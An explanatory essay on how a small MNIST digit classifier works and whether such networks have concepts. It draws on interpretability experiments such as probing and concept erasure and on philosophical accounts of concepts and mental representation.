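# Concepts and causal tracing in small trained classifiers

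## The digit classifier and how it works

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of weighted sums. The weights come from training on examples, not from a programmer. A digit classifier is among the simplest useful networks. It takes a small image of a handwritten digit and returns a label from 0 to 9. A modest one labels about 98 of every 100 new digits correctly after less than a minute of training. Anyone can print out every number inside it, but the printout doesn't make it obvious how the network arrives at a label, or whether a network that labels threes correctly has any concept of a three.

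### The MNIST digits

The usual training material is MNIST, a set of 70,000 grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) describe making it from two collections from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (MNIST is short for "modified NIST"). Census Bureau employees wrote the digits in one collection and high-school students those in the other, and the employees' digits were much cleaner. NIST had meant the clean collection for training and the messy one for testing, so a classifier's score would have depended heavily on this split. The 1998 team mixed the two collections and put 250 of the students in the training set and the other 250 in the test set, so a classifier can't do well on a student's test digits by having seen that student's handwriting.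 They then shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and put its centre of mass in the middle of the frame. The original images were pure black and white, and the shrinking produced the greys.

Their test set also had 60,000 images originally, but a subset of 10,000 became the standard one. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the unrecorded processing steps and restored the missing 50,000 images. This let them check whether twenty-five years of work on the same 10,000 images had made the published scores unreliable. On the restored digits, error rates differed slightly from the published ones, but the ranking of classifiers stayed broadly the same.

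The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that researchers now widely consider MNIST too easy for current work. People recognise essentially all of its digits. This easiness is mostly an advantage for studying mechanism, because a very small network is enough to classify the digits.

### From pixels to a label

The running example is the network from the beginners' tutorial for TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning. It has 784 inputs (one per pixel), 128 hidden units and 10 outputs (one per digit). A *unit* is a place in the network that holds a single number, called its *activation*, which depends on the image. A *layer* is a set of units that all compute their activations from the same previous set. A hidden layer is one that is neither the input nor the output.

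Write $x_1, \dots, x_{784}$ for the brightness of the pixels, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Hidden unit $j$ multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant of its own called the bias:

$$z_j = \sum_{i=1}^{784} W_{ji}\, x_i + b_j$$

It then applies a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

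$$h_j = \max(0, z_j)$$

The result $h_j$ is the unit's activation. Each output unit $k$ takes another weighted sum, this time over the 128 hidden activations:

$$\ell_k = \sum_{j=1}^{128} V_{kj}\, h_j + c_k$$

These ten scores, the *logits*, can be any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into ten positive numbers that add up to 1, which people treat as probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_{m=0}^{9} e^{\ell_m}}$$

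The network's label is the digit with the largest $p_k$. This whole calculation, from pixels to probabilities, is the *forward pass*.

Without the ReLU, the hidden layer would serve no purpose. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so the two layers would collapse into one, and the network would be a linear classifier, in which each pixel independently raises or lowers each digit's score. LeCun and colleagues' linear classifier got 12% of the MNIST test digits wrong, compared with about 2% for the network described here.

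The network has 101,770 parameters. The first layer, which connects the pixels to the hidden units, has $784 \times 128$ weights and 128 biases, or 100,480 parameters. The second has $128 \times 10$ weights and 10 biases, or 1,290. The course notebook *Tennsorflow Hello world* trains the same network, and the software prints the same total there. Almost 99% of the parameters are in the first layer.

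### How training sets the weights

The weights start out random, and training adjusts them with the help of a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network is about an image whose label is known. Here the loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct digit, so it is zero when the network gives the correct digit a probability of 1. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits has a loss of $-\log(1/10)$, about 2.3. In TensorFlow's tutorial the untrained network gives the first training image, a 5, only a 4.4% probability of being a 5, which makes a loss of 3.12. Calculus then supplies, for every parameter, the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter. For an output weight the slope is

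$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial V_{kj}} = (p_k - t_k)\, h_j$$

where $t_k$ is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. A small step against the slope raises the score for 5 and lowers the other nine scores. The change is largest on the weights from the most active hidden units. A procedure called backpropagation passes the same errors $p_k - t_k$ back through the output weights to get the slopes for the first layer. The tutorial's program repeats this on small batches of images, 1,875 batches to a pass through the training set, using a variant of the method called Adam that tunes the step size for each parameter separately. It also zeroes a random fifth of the hidden activations at each training step (this is *dropout*, which discourages reliance on any one unit, adds no parameters, and switches off after training). After five passes the network labels 97.82% of the test images correctly.

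The notebook's run of the same network ended at 97.54%. Training from a different random start gives different weights, here with almost the same accuracy, so this design does not learn one unique solution. The training procedure uses only pixel values and labels, and nothing in it refers to strokes, loops, or three being one more than two.

### Directions

For any one image, the state of the hidden layer is a list of 128 activations, $h_1, \dots, h_{128}$. A *direction* is a choice of 128 coefficients $d_1, \dots, d_{128}$, and the layer's value along that direction is $\sum_j d_j h_j$. An individual unit is the direction with one coefficient equal to 1 and all the others 0. There are infinitely many other directions, and the value along one of them might correspond to something that no single unit does.

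Some directions matter by construction. The output weights for the digit 3 are a direction, and the logit for 3 is the hidden layer's value along it plus a constant. The choice between a 3 and an 8 also comes down to one direction, because the softmax denominators cancel:

$$\log \frac{p_3}{p_8} = \ell_3 - \ell_8 = \sum_j (V_{3j} - V_{8j})\, h_j + (c_3 - c_8)$$

We need experiments, not just the formulas, to find out whether other directions in the layer correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as slant or a gap on the left-hand side.

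The weights going into a hidden unit are easier to look at, because there is one for each of the 784 pixels and they can be drawn as a 28 by 28 picture. A course at the University of Washington does this for all 40 hidden units of a similar network.

### Convolutional networks

Every hidden unit in the running network takes input from every pixel. As LeCun and colleagues point out, the order of the pixels therefore makes no difference to training, as long as it is the same for all images. Shuffling the pixels of every MNIST image in the same way would make the digits unrecognizable to people, but the network would learn to label them just as well.

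A *convolutional network* uses the fact that nearby pixels are related. In LeNet-5, which the 1998 team designed for digits, each unit in the first hidden layer takes input only from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. The units come in six groups, and all the units in a group share the same 25 weights and one bias, so each group applies one small pattern detector at every position in the image. The layer therefore has only 156 trainable parameters for 122,304 connections. If the digit moves a little to the right, the activations move with it. Later layers average over neighbouring positions, which discards the exact location of a feature but keeps the rough arrangement of features. LeNet-5 got 0.95% of the test digits wrong, while the fully connected networks with one hidden layer in the same comparison got between 4.5% and 4.7% wrong. Later training methods have narrowed that gap. For example, the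 running example network gets 2.2% wrong.

### The story of strokes and loops

Popular introductions often explain the hidden layers as detecting parts of digits. 3Blue1Brown's lesson *But what is a Neural Network?* describes a network with two hidden layers of 16 units each. In its explanation, units in the first layer respond to short edges, units in the second respond to loops and long lines made of those edges, and the outputs respond to the right combinations, so that a loop above a vertical line gives a 9. Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* gives a version with one hidden layer in the chapter *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, where four hidden units each detect one piece of a 0 and the output for 0 goes up when all four are active. For networks with more layers, Nielsen writes of a "hierarchy of concepts", which is a much stronger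 claim than saying that certain units respond to certain strokes.

Neither source presents the story as a finding. 3Blue1Brown calls it a hope, and Nielsen says that his account is "just a heuristic" and that nothing forces a network to work that way. It is best to treat it as a hypothesis with two parts:

- Some hidden unit (or direction) has a high value when a particular stroke is present, whoever wrote it, and a low value when it is absent.
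- The output depends on that unit in the way the story requires, so that silencing the unit would cost the network the digits that contain the stroke.

A unit might track a stroke but have almost no influence on the label.

The story is also more plausible for some designs than for others. A first-layer unit in LeNet-5 receives 25 neighbouring pixels, so it can hardly respond to anything except an edge, a corner or some other local pattern. A hidden unit in the running network receives all 784 pixels, and nothing in its design or training favours compact strokes over patterns scattered across the image. 3Blue1Brown later examined the trained version of the lesson's network in *Analyzing our neural network* and concluded that it did "not at all" match the story.

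### Two questions

One question about a network that labels threes correctly is whether it has a concept of a three. Another is what we can learn about how it reaches the label by changing its internal activations and watching the output. Answering either question can leave the other open, so even a good account of the mechanism may not show whether the network has the concept.

A classifier's accuracy alone is not enough to establish how it works. Nielsen describes a classifier that measures only how dark an image is and picks the digit with the closest average darkness. It gets 22.25% of the test images right, against 10% for guessing. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps all 60,000 training images, finds those closest to the new image pixel by pixel, and uses their labels. In LeCun and colleagues' comparison, it got 5.0% of the test digits wrong, and a fully connected network with 300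 hidden units got 4.7% wrong. The error rates are nearly the same, even though the network keeps no training images. Concluding that the network has a concept of a three because it sorts new threes reliably therefore gives no information about which of its units matter, or whether any of them has to do with loops.

We know the nearest-neighbour classifier's mechanism completely, but that doesn't settle whether it has a concept of a three. Someone who thinks a concept is simply an ability to sort will say it does, allowing for its errors. Someone who thinks having the concept takes more, such as being able to infer that three things are one more than two things, will say it doesn't. They can agree on every fact about how the classifier works, and further experiments on it won't resolve their disagreement, because they disagree about what a concept is.

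The questions are related, though. On some accounts, having a concept requires an internal state that stands for the concept's object and plays a certain role in what the system does. If such an account is right, the results of intervening on the network are evidence about its concepts, because they help show what role a state plays, but these experiments can't supply the account itself.

### Why small networks are the test case

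Methods for explaining networks are hard to evaluate on large networks, because nobody knows the correct explanation. They are easier to evaluate on a small network, such as one with 128 hidden units, because one can check the explanation against the weights. If a method gives a misleading explanation of a network that small, there isn't much reason to trust it on networks too large to check this way.

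All 101,770 parameters of the example network fit in a small file, and we can inspect every step of its calculation. But as Nielsen points out, we don't immediately understand how the network does what it does just by having the learned weights.

The possibility of intervening adds a good deal to that. An experimenter can stop the forward pass at the hidden layer, overwrite any activation with any number, and let the calculation go on from there. No brain allows this with anything like the same precision. In the running network the effect on the logits is even available as a formula. Replacing $h_j$ by some other value $a$ changes the logit for digit $k$ by exactly

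$$V_{kj}\,(a - h_j)$$

and changes to several hidden units simply add up, because nothing nonlinear stands between the hidden layer and the logits. With a second hidden layer this stops being true in general, since the first layer's changes then pass through another nonlinear function on the way to the output. Even in the running network the final label can hold steady through many such changes and then flip, because it depends only on which logit is largest.

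In the smallest networks, a computer can also check every candidate explanation. A network with ten hidden units has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ subsets of those units, and the computer can test whether each subset is enough to produce the behaviour. The running network is far too big for this because its 128 hidden units have about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ subsets, and that doesn't count explanations that leave out individual connections.

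## What it takes to have a concept

A network that labels threes might have a concept of any of three different things. The first is a shape, roughly two bowls, one above the other, both open to the left. The second is the class of marks that people count as threes. The third is the number three, which is how many sides a triangle has and doesn't look like anything.

The shape of a 3 and the class of marks that count as threes overlap a lot, but they aren't the same. Some people write a 3 with a flat top and a sharp corner, and readers still count it as a three. The Cyrillic letter З has the right shape, but in a Russian word it isn't a three. Whether a mark is a three depends partly on what the writer meant and what readers will accept. The number three is even less tied to the shape, since III and 三 also stand for it.

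### What the training could supply

The training images contain plenty of information about shape, and the labels group them the way people do, so the network gets a large sample of the class of marks. But MNIST has no Cyrillic letters, so nothing in it separates the class from the shape. The network also has no output for "not a digit" among its ten, so it would have to label a З as some digit, most likely 3.

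About the number three, the training supplies nothing. To see this, take any reshuffling $\pi$ of the ten labels, for instance one on which threes get the label 7 and sevens get the label 0. Then move each output unit's weights and bias to the unit with the new label:

$$V'_{\pi(k)\,j} = V_{kj}, \qquad c'_{\pi(k)} = c_k$$

The new network gives label $\pi(k)$ exactly the probability that the old one gave label $k$, so its loss on every image is the same. Learning to call threes "7" is therefore the same problem as learning to call them "3", and the same hidden layer works for both. The loss also doesn't depend on how close a wrong label is to the right one. For an image of a 3, putting probability on 4 raises the loss exactly as much as putting the same probability on 9.

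Most of what there is to know about a number is how it relates to other numbers. The philosopher Gareth Evans held that three is singled out by its place in the series of numbers, as Sainsbury (2025) notes in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*. Evans also thought that coming to use a name is easy, but that being able to think about the thing it names is intellectually demanding. Even if the network's output "3" counts as a name for the number, the network can only use the name and can't think about the number.

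### Sorting, prototypes and exemplars

Some philosophers take concepts to be abilities, but this view leaves open which abilities they are. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the concept of a cat might amount, at least in part, to the ability to tell cats from non-cats. If that ability were enough, the digit network would have a concept of the marks. But Robert Brandom, whom an earlier edition of the encyclopedia lists among the ability theorists, thinks that sorting is far from enough.

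Psychologists have mostly asked what information people use when they categorise things. Shea's *Concepts* (2024) describes how they first looked for definitions and found very few that worked. Eleanor Rosch then proposed prototypes, which are sets of properties that members of a category typically have. People are slower and less accurate with atypical members, as her proposal predicts. On another proposal, people store a few examples and judge a new thing by how close it is to them. The nearest-neighbour digit classifier does this literally, with 60,000 stored examples. The neural network may also be less accurate on odd-looking threes, but it can't be slower on them, because a forward pass takes the same number of steps for every image.

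Shea reserves "concept" for the mental representation that refers to a thing, and calls the information a thinker uses about that thing a "conception" of it. One reason to separate them is that prototypes don't combine the way concepts seem to. A typical pet fish is something like a goldfish, which is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. So even a full inventory of what the network uses to recognise threes would describe only its conception of them, and wouldn't settle whether the network has a concept of threes.

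### Combination and inference

For Fodor (1998), in *Concepts*, a concept is a particular thing in the head, something like a word in an inner language. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, quote five conditions from the book:

- Concepts are mental particulars that work as causes and effects.
- They apply to things in the world.
- They are constituents of thoughts and of one another, and the whole gets its content from the parts.
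- People learn quite a lot of them.
- They are public, so two people can have the very same one.

Fodor is also an atomist, meaning he thinks that having one concept doesn't depend on having any particular others. A concept gets its content from a lawlike causal link to what it is about (how such a link could fix a content and still leave room for error is a separate problem). A thinker could therefore have BACHELOR without having UNMARRIED, even though every bachelor is unmarried. Similarly, a system could have THREE without having ONE MORE THAN TWO. That should help the digit network, but the requirement that concepts combine counts against it, because its state for a 3 leads only to a label, where the calculation stops. The review *Lessons in Mentalese* in Times Higher Education finds a tension in Fodor's position here. If a representation can't mean a property unless it can join with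 others into a whole sentence, then nobody can have just one concept.

Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom explain having a concept in terms of inference. Sellars argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that nobody has the concept of green without having many other concepts. Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to say "red" when it sees red things. The two may be equally reliable, but the person can also conclude that the thing has a colour, has to deny that it is green all over, and can offer the report as a reason for doing something. On this view, responding reliably is not enough to have a concept, since even iron reliably rusts in wet surroundings and not in dry ones.

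Fodor objects that inferential roles are too coarse to tell concepts apart. Suppose you know only that flangs are a sort of machine part, and that glanfs are too. You can draw the same inferences about both, yet you can sensibly wonder whether a glanf is a flang, so you seem to have two concepts. This objection is much weaker for numbers, because no two numbers play the same role in arithmetic. Shea also mentions an argument from the developmental psychologist Susan Carey that a principle about counting is part of what it is to grasp natural numbers. It is hard to see how anything could have a concept of the number three without any arithmetic, whatever the right account of concepts like BACHELOR.

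Evans's *Generality Constraint*, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), is the condition that anyone who can think that $a$ is $F$ must also be able to think that $b$ is $F$, for any other thing $b$ they can think about, and that $a$ is $G$, for any other property $G$ they have a concept of. For example, someone who can think that Anji loves Bryce can think that Bryce loves Anji. The motivation is that thinking that $a$ is $F$ uses two abilities, one for thinking of $a$ and one for thinking of things as $F$. If someone could use one of these abilities only in combination with the other, there would be little reason to count them as separate. The constraint is controversial at full strength, and *The generality of particular thought* argues against the strong version and for a weaker one.

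### Accounts designed for animals

Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels (2007) developed a more liberal account based on a real parrot, Alex. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge 2024) describes the account and the experiments behind it. Irene Pepperberg showed Alex pairs of objects and asked in what respect, such as colour or shape, they were the same or different. He could answer even when the objects were new to him. Newen and Bartels conclude that having one concept requires a "minimal semantic net". To have a concept of red, an animal needs a concept of at least one contrasting colour and at least two contrasting concepts of another kind, such as round and square, which combine with the colours but not with each other. These representations must be independent of the present stimulus and involve more abstraction than grouping similar stimuli together. An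 animal meets the conditions if crediting it with these abilities is the most fruitful way to explain its behaviour.

Boge also draws on Elisabeth Camp (2009), who imagines a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third dog always as a threat. The dog seems able to recombine its representations of individuals with its representations of their properties. Camp adds that many kinds of animals can represent places where they are not and find new routes there, so their representations don't depend on what is in front of them.

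People who study animals often use "concept" in a weaker sense than this. As Shea notes, they often ask only whether an animal's behaviour generalises across a category. The digit network has a concept of the marks in that sense.

### Four hard cases

The accounts differ on which of these have concepts: a thermostat, the parrot that says "red", the digit network, and a larger network that takes two images of digits and reports the larger digit and the sum.

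| Account | Thermostat | Parrot that says "red" | Digit network | Network that also compares and adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting ability | Yes, of cold | Yes, of red | Yes, of the marks | Yes, of the marks |
| Prototypes | No, it has one threshold | Probably | Partly | Partly |
| Atoms that combine | No | No sign of it | No | Depends on its internal states |
| Inferential role | No | No | No | Partly, of the number |
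| Generality Constraint | No | No | No | Only if it copes with new pairs |
| Minimal semantic net | No | No | No | Doubtful |

The digit network gets a "no" on the Generality Constraint because it has no separate state that stands for the image it is labelling. The image is just whatever the network is processing, and the network can't do anything with it except label it. The network seems at first to pass, because it can give any of ten labels to any image. If it can "think" that this image is a 3, it can also "think" that this image is a 4 and that another image is a 3. But a thermostat would pass in the same way, with two labels and any number of rooms, and it too has no separate state that stands for the room.

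The classifier fails the test of the minimal semantic net because its ten labels all contrast along a single dimension, and it has no outputs for a second dimension, such as slant or thickness, that could combine with them. It also does nothing without an input image.

The network that compares and adds is the interesting case, because the relabelling argument now almost fails. Suppose a reshuffling $\pi$ of the digits leaves the addition task intact, apart from new names for the sums. Since $a + (a+2) = (a+1) + (a+1)$, the reshuffled digits must satisfy

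$$\pi(a) + \pi(a+2) = 2\,\pi(a+1)$$

so $\pi$ goes up or down by the same amount at every step. With only the digits 0 to 9 available, that amount has to be 1 or −1. Either every digit keeps its label, or the whole series runs backwards, with 3 and 6 changing places. Training on sums therefore does supply the order of the digits, up to a reversal, and training on "larger" settles the direction (provided that nobody renames "larger" and "smaller" as well).

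This shows only what the training makes available. There are just 100 ordered pairs of digits, and a network could store the answer to each separately, without a common state for three that it uses in every pair containing a 3. Leaving some pairs out of training would test for this. A network that has seen 3 with 5 and 5 with 4, but never 3 with 4, should still add 3 and 4 correctly if it has learned something general. Under the Generality Constraint, failure would count heavily against the network having the concept of three. A correct answer would make a common state for three more plausible, but finding that state would still take experiments on the network's internals. Even then, the network couldn't count three apples, which anyone who agrees with Carey will consider a serious gap.

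### The argument from reliable sorting

The case for crediting the plain digit network with a concept rests on its accuracy. Spelled out, it has three premises:

1. The network nearly always gives the right label to threes it has never met.
2. A system that does this can tell threes from everything else.
3. A system that can tell threes from everything else has the concept of a three.

Therefore, the network has the concept of a three.

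Premise 1 is true of the MNIST test set, but those images were shrunk and centred in the same way as the training images. Boge describes experiments on larger image classifiers in which simulated snow or a few random added pixels caused mistakes, and heavier snow wasn't always worse. A defender can reply that people make mistakes too. Lovering and Pavlick point out that someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk can still have the concept of a cat. This seems right, but if people can have a concept and still sort badly, then having a concept is different from sorting well, and good sorting is weaker evidence of having a concept than the argument needs.

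The problem with premise 2 is the phrase "everything else", which in training meant only the nine other digits. Adding an eleventh output for marks that aren't digits and training the network on letters as well would probably fix the most obvious failures. It wouldn't fix З, because the image alone often doesn't show whether the mark is a letter or a digit, and people use the surrounding text to decide.

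The accounts disagree about premise 3. Brandom would reject it because of the parrot. Someone who thinks a concept is just a sorting ability can accept that the parrot has one, and perhaps the thermostat too, but then the conclusion is very modest. Having a concept in this sense gives us no reason to expect the network to treat 3 as less than 4, or as anything but a kind of mark. The argument seems to show more only because "the concept of a three" could also mean a concept of the number, which none of the premises are about.

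### Unit tests for Fodor's conditions

Lovering and Pavlick turned several of Fodor's conditions into tests for trained networks. They assumed that Fodor was right about human concepts only for the sake of the experiment, and built a task in which the correct concepts have parts.

The task is to sort synthetic images into 18 classes, which have made-up names such as "dax" and "blick" and 1,000 training images each. Every class combines one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two strokes (clean or fuzzy). A dax has clean ovals in a horizontal layout. When 150 people sorted new images after seeing three examples of each class, the majority label was correct only 63% of the time, largely because the fuzzy edges were hard to see.

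Lovering and Pavlick used five networks to turn the images into activations. Three had been pretrained on large collections of photographs: a residual network trained on ImageNet, and a residual network and a vision transformer from CLIP, which learned from captioned images. The other two, a residual network and a small convolutional network, started from random weights. On top of each network, they trained a linear classifier to name the class and linear probes to detect the layout, the shape and the stroke. To remove a concept, they found the direction that best separated its instances and erased the activations' value along it.

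**Groundedness** requires the class label to change when only the relevant visual feature changes. The networks got about 98% right on images that differed only in this way. Lovering and Pavlick also made colour a misleading clue in training, for example by making 99% of the daxes red. The pretrained networks still got about 75% right on images where the clue no longer held, compared with 5.6% for guessing. As they acknowledge, this test effectively requires only good labelling, so it adds little to premise 1.

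**Reusability.** A probe for "vertical" trained on some classes should work on classes it has never seen. Probes trained on 15 classes did well on the other three, but accuracy on unseen classes fell to around 75% when the probes were trained on only one class for each value. Success on unseen classes is better evidence of a concept than accurate labelling, because it suggests that the probe detects the same feature in ovals and rectangles.

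**Modularity.** Erasing layout should stop the probe from detecting layout without affecting the detection of shape or stroke. The networks largely passed this test too, but with the narrower training, erasing one feature sometimes damaged the others.

**Causality.** Erasing layout should also stop the classifier from telling apart classes that differ only in layout. All five networks failed this test, because the classifier still told those classes apart far better than chance. Erasing more directions didn't help, because it worsened performance on every feature, including those it should have left intact.

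A little algebra shows how a network can pass the modularity test and fail the causality test. Write $h$ for the activations, $d$ for the erased direction (scaled to length 1), and $w_k$ for the classifier's weights for class $k$. Erasing $d$ replaces $h$ with $h - (d \cdot h)\,d$, which changes the score for class $k$ by

$$-(d \cdot h)(w_k \cdot d)$$

If $w_k \cdot d$ is close to zero for every class, the erasure hardly affects the label, however well the probe could predict layout from the component along $d$. The classifier would be getting its information about layout from somewhere else.

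Lovering and Pavlick consider a more charitable explanation, on which a network first represents the parts, then in later layers represents "dax" as a separate symbol, and the classifier uses only that symbol. The evidence for this was mixed. The parts became detectable in earlier layers than the classes did, and the overall error rates were about what one would expect if the classes depended on the parts. But for most of the networks, the probes and the classifier made their mistakes on different images until the final layer. The method of erasing may also have been at fault, since it removes only linear information. Lovering and Pavlick suggest replacing it with newer methods from Tucker and colleagues (2021) and Meng and colleagues (2022), and expect the results to differ. So the causality result leaves open whether networks have causally active concepts.

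There is positive evidence about causes for a different kind of network, one that generates pictures. In an experiment Boge discusses, David Bau and colleagues (2018) identified units in such a network whose activity correlated with trees in the pictures. As they set more of these units to zero, fewer trees appeared.

Even a network that passed all four tests wouldn't fully meet Fodor's conditions, because the composite concepts here are simple lists of features whose order makes no difference. Nothing in the task resembles the difference between Anji loving Bryce and Bryce loving Anji.

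### Extension and meaning

Gottlob Frege distinguished a concept's *extension*, the things it applies to, from its meaning. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) applies this distinction to networks, using a deliberately undemanding theory that ties concepts to abilities and doesn't require consciousness. A network trains on part of an extension, the examples that people labelled using their knowledge of what the label means. For Räz, having the meaning involves representing some inferential relations, for example that a cat is an animal and usually has fur and four legs.

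Räz thinks that networks pick up some of this. One network that learned to classify scenes seems to have developed a detector for aeroplanes, which helped it recognise airfields and hangars, although nobody had labelled any aeroplanes for it. The corresponding finding for digits would be a state that responds to closed loops and contributes to the scores for 0, 6, 8 and 9. This would probably not be an inferential relation in Brandom's sense. A positive weight from "loop" to "9" raises the score for 9 when the loop state's activation rises, but the network doesn't treat the loop as a reason for anything.

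A more practical difficulty is saying which concept a researcher has found. The methods Räz reviews all rely at some point on sets of instances, and a set of instances fits many meanings. Where we see an aeroplane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. A state that is active for 0, 6, 8 and 9 might respond to closed strokes, to patches of background surrounded by ink, or just to those four digits. Räz recommends checking whether independent methods find the same concept, and using synthetic images with labels for the intermediate features as well as the classes. Lovering and Pavlick's shapes are images of this sort. Labels for the parts would let a researcher test "closed stroke" against other labelled features, but not against features nobody had thought to label.

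### States that do a concept's work

Boge proposes a middle position between saying that networks have concepts and saying that they only fit curves. A *functional concept proxy* is a state that plays the same causal roles as a concept in one set of tasks but fails to do so in some task outside that set. Whether a state is a proxy therefore depends on which tasks are being considered. The definition is deliberately permissive, and Boge allows that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", although only because its designers built it that way. Boge considers deep networks special because they develop proxies that nobody designed into them.

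Boge's evidence that these are only proxies comes from the kinds of mistakes networks make. The picture generator that drew trees also had units that produced greyish-violet smudges, and Bau and colleagues improved its pictures by switching those units off. A person who learned what belongs in a bedroom would not learn that beds go with smudges. Boge concludes that the generator had learned correlations between patterns of pixels and had no semantic net. He finds it contrived to say instead that the generator had an unfamiliar concept of a smudge, because the correlations explain the behaviour equally well without one.

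That seems reasonable for smudges, but it is less clear that mistakes can support the general conclusion. Shea's entry describes a view on which people who believe that arthritis can occur in muscles still have the concept of arthritis, even though their conception of it is badly mistaken. A network's strange association might likewise be a mistaken conception of a concept it does have. Boge's other reason for caution avoids this problem. People can enrich a concept by connecting it with others they already understand, while a typical network has a fixed set of connections and trains towards a single objective. Boge says this doesn't settle the matter, and expects that crediting networks with concepts will become easier to defend as they take in more kinds of input.

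The idea of a proxy fits the digit network well. If some state in its hidden layer carries the information that an image shows a 3, and the label depends on that state, then that state does what a concept of the marks would do in the task of labelling MNIST digits, and so would be a proxy for that concept. It wouldn't even be a proxy for a concept of the number, because the network performs no task in which the number matters. For example, the network has no way to take in or answer the question of whether the 3 in the image is one more than 2.

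## What makes an internal state stand for something

A hidden layer can carry the information that an image shows a 3 even if none of its states stands for a 3. Similarly, tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but they don't represent anything for the tree. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) treats information as whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history, so even a rock conveys some. Information in this sense is always true, so it differs from a representation, which can be false.

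Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions that most philosophers of cognitive science would accept in some form. A pattern of activations represents a property if:

- the activations carry information about the property (**information**);
- the system uses that information to perform its task (**use**);
- the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for some input (**misrepresentation**).

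Harding had language models in mind, but the conditions apply to any network that we can split into an upstream part that produces the activations and a downstream part that turns them into an output. In the running example, we split the network at the hidden layer. Each condition can hold without the next. Harding calls them building blocks for a theory and doesn't claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

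### Information without use

The usual measure of information is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the activations $h$ reduces uncertainty about a property $Z$:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If the ten digits are equally common, the uncertainty about which one an image shows is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits. A state that reveals only whether the image is a 3 removes about 0.47 bits of that uncertainty.

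Carrying information about the digit is too common to be what makes a state represent it. Even an untrained hidden layer with random weights carries a good deal of information about the digit. A hidden layer gets all its information from the pixels, so it can't carry more information about the digit than the image does. If information were enough, the image itself would be the best representation of the digit.

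The trained network also has plenty of room for information that it can't use. A probe can read a property from a direction that the output weights ignore, which is one way to fail Lovering and Pavlick's causality test. In the running network, such a direction $d$ satisfies

$$\sum_{j} V_{kj}\, d_j = 0 \quad \text{for every digit } k$$

This is ten equations in 128 unknowns, so there are at least 118 independent solutions, and a property such as the digit's slant might vary along one of them. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the general point that a system can have high mutual information with something in its environment and still have no state that represents it.

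Probes test whether activations carry information about a property. To test whether the system uses that information, Harding proposes an intervention that reduces it, as the downstream part of the system decodes it, and leaves the activations otherwise unchanged. If the output gets worse, the system was using the information. Because we don't know how the downstream part decodes the activations, Harding requires the intervention to reduce the information for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for that part, such as every linear probe that is no larger than necessary. The same activations also carry information about many properties, so an intervention aimed at loops might disturb stroke thickness too.

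### Use without error

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey asks what a state must do before calling it a representation explains anything, a question he calls the *job description challenge*. A gun's firing pin moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, and the gun needs that movement to fire. The pin therefore carries information about the trigger, and the gun uses that information. But once we know that the pin passes on a push, we understand it completely, and calling it a representation of the trigger adds nothing. A hidden unit looks uncomfortably similar, since it receives a signal from the pixels and passes it on to the logits.

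One answer to Ramsey is that a representation can be wrong. If the pin moves because somebody dropped the gun, the gun has misfired, but it would be odd to call the pin mistaken about the trigger. A representation is supposed to help explain a system's failures as well as its successes. Harding includes the third condition for this reason, following Shea (2018). In Shea's account, a representation is incorrect relative to a *task function*, which is something the system does robustly and that evolution or learning has stabilised.

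Fred Dretske's account of information makes it hard to explain how a state can be in error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Dretske holds that a state indicates a condition only if the condition obtains and its probability, given the state, is one (assuming that certain background conditions hold), so nothing can indicate falsely. The digit network's top score for 8 sometimes comes from a 3, so by this standard it doesn't indicate an 8, unless we count every image the network misclassifies as a breakdown in the background conditions. Dretske's remedy was that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Things don't always perform their functions, so this leaves room for error, provided that something settles what the function is.

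*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves, so the criteria for representation can leave error out. It also objects that tying the criteria to a particular task makes claims about representation less general. Leaving error out may be reasonable if the aim is only to find out whether a network represents anything. But it doesn't help much in working out *which* property a state represents, because without some notion of error, a state's content could be whatever causes it.

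### The smudged 3

Suppose someone writes a 3 and then drags a sleeve across it, so that the ink closes both gaps on the left. The network gives this image a probability of 0.90 of being an 8 and 0.08 of being a 3. Call the state in which 8 has the highest score $R$. There are two ways to describe what happened:

- $R$ stands for 8, and here it misrepresents a 3.
- $R$ stands for "8 or smudged 3", and here it is correct.

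Both descriptions fit every weight, activation and output. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, after Jerry Fodor's 1984 version of it. It defeats the simplest causal theory, on which a state represents whatever always causes it. On that theory, the cause of any apparent error becomes part of what the state represents, so there are no errors.

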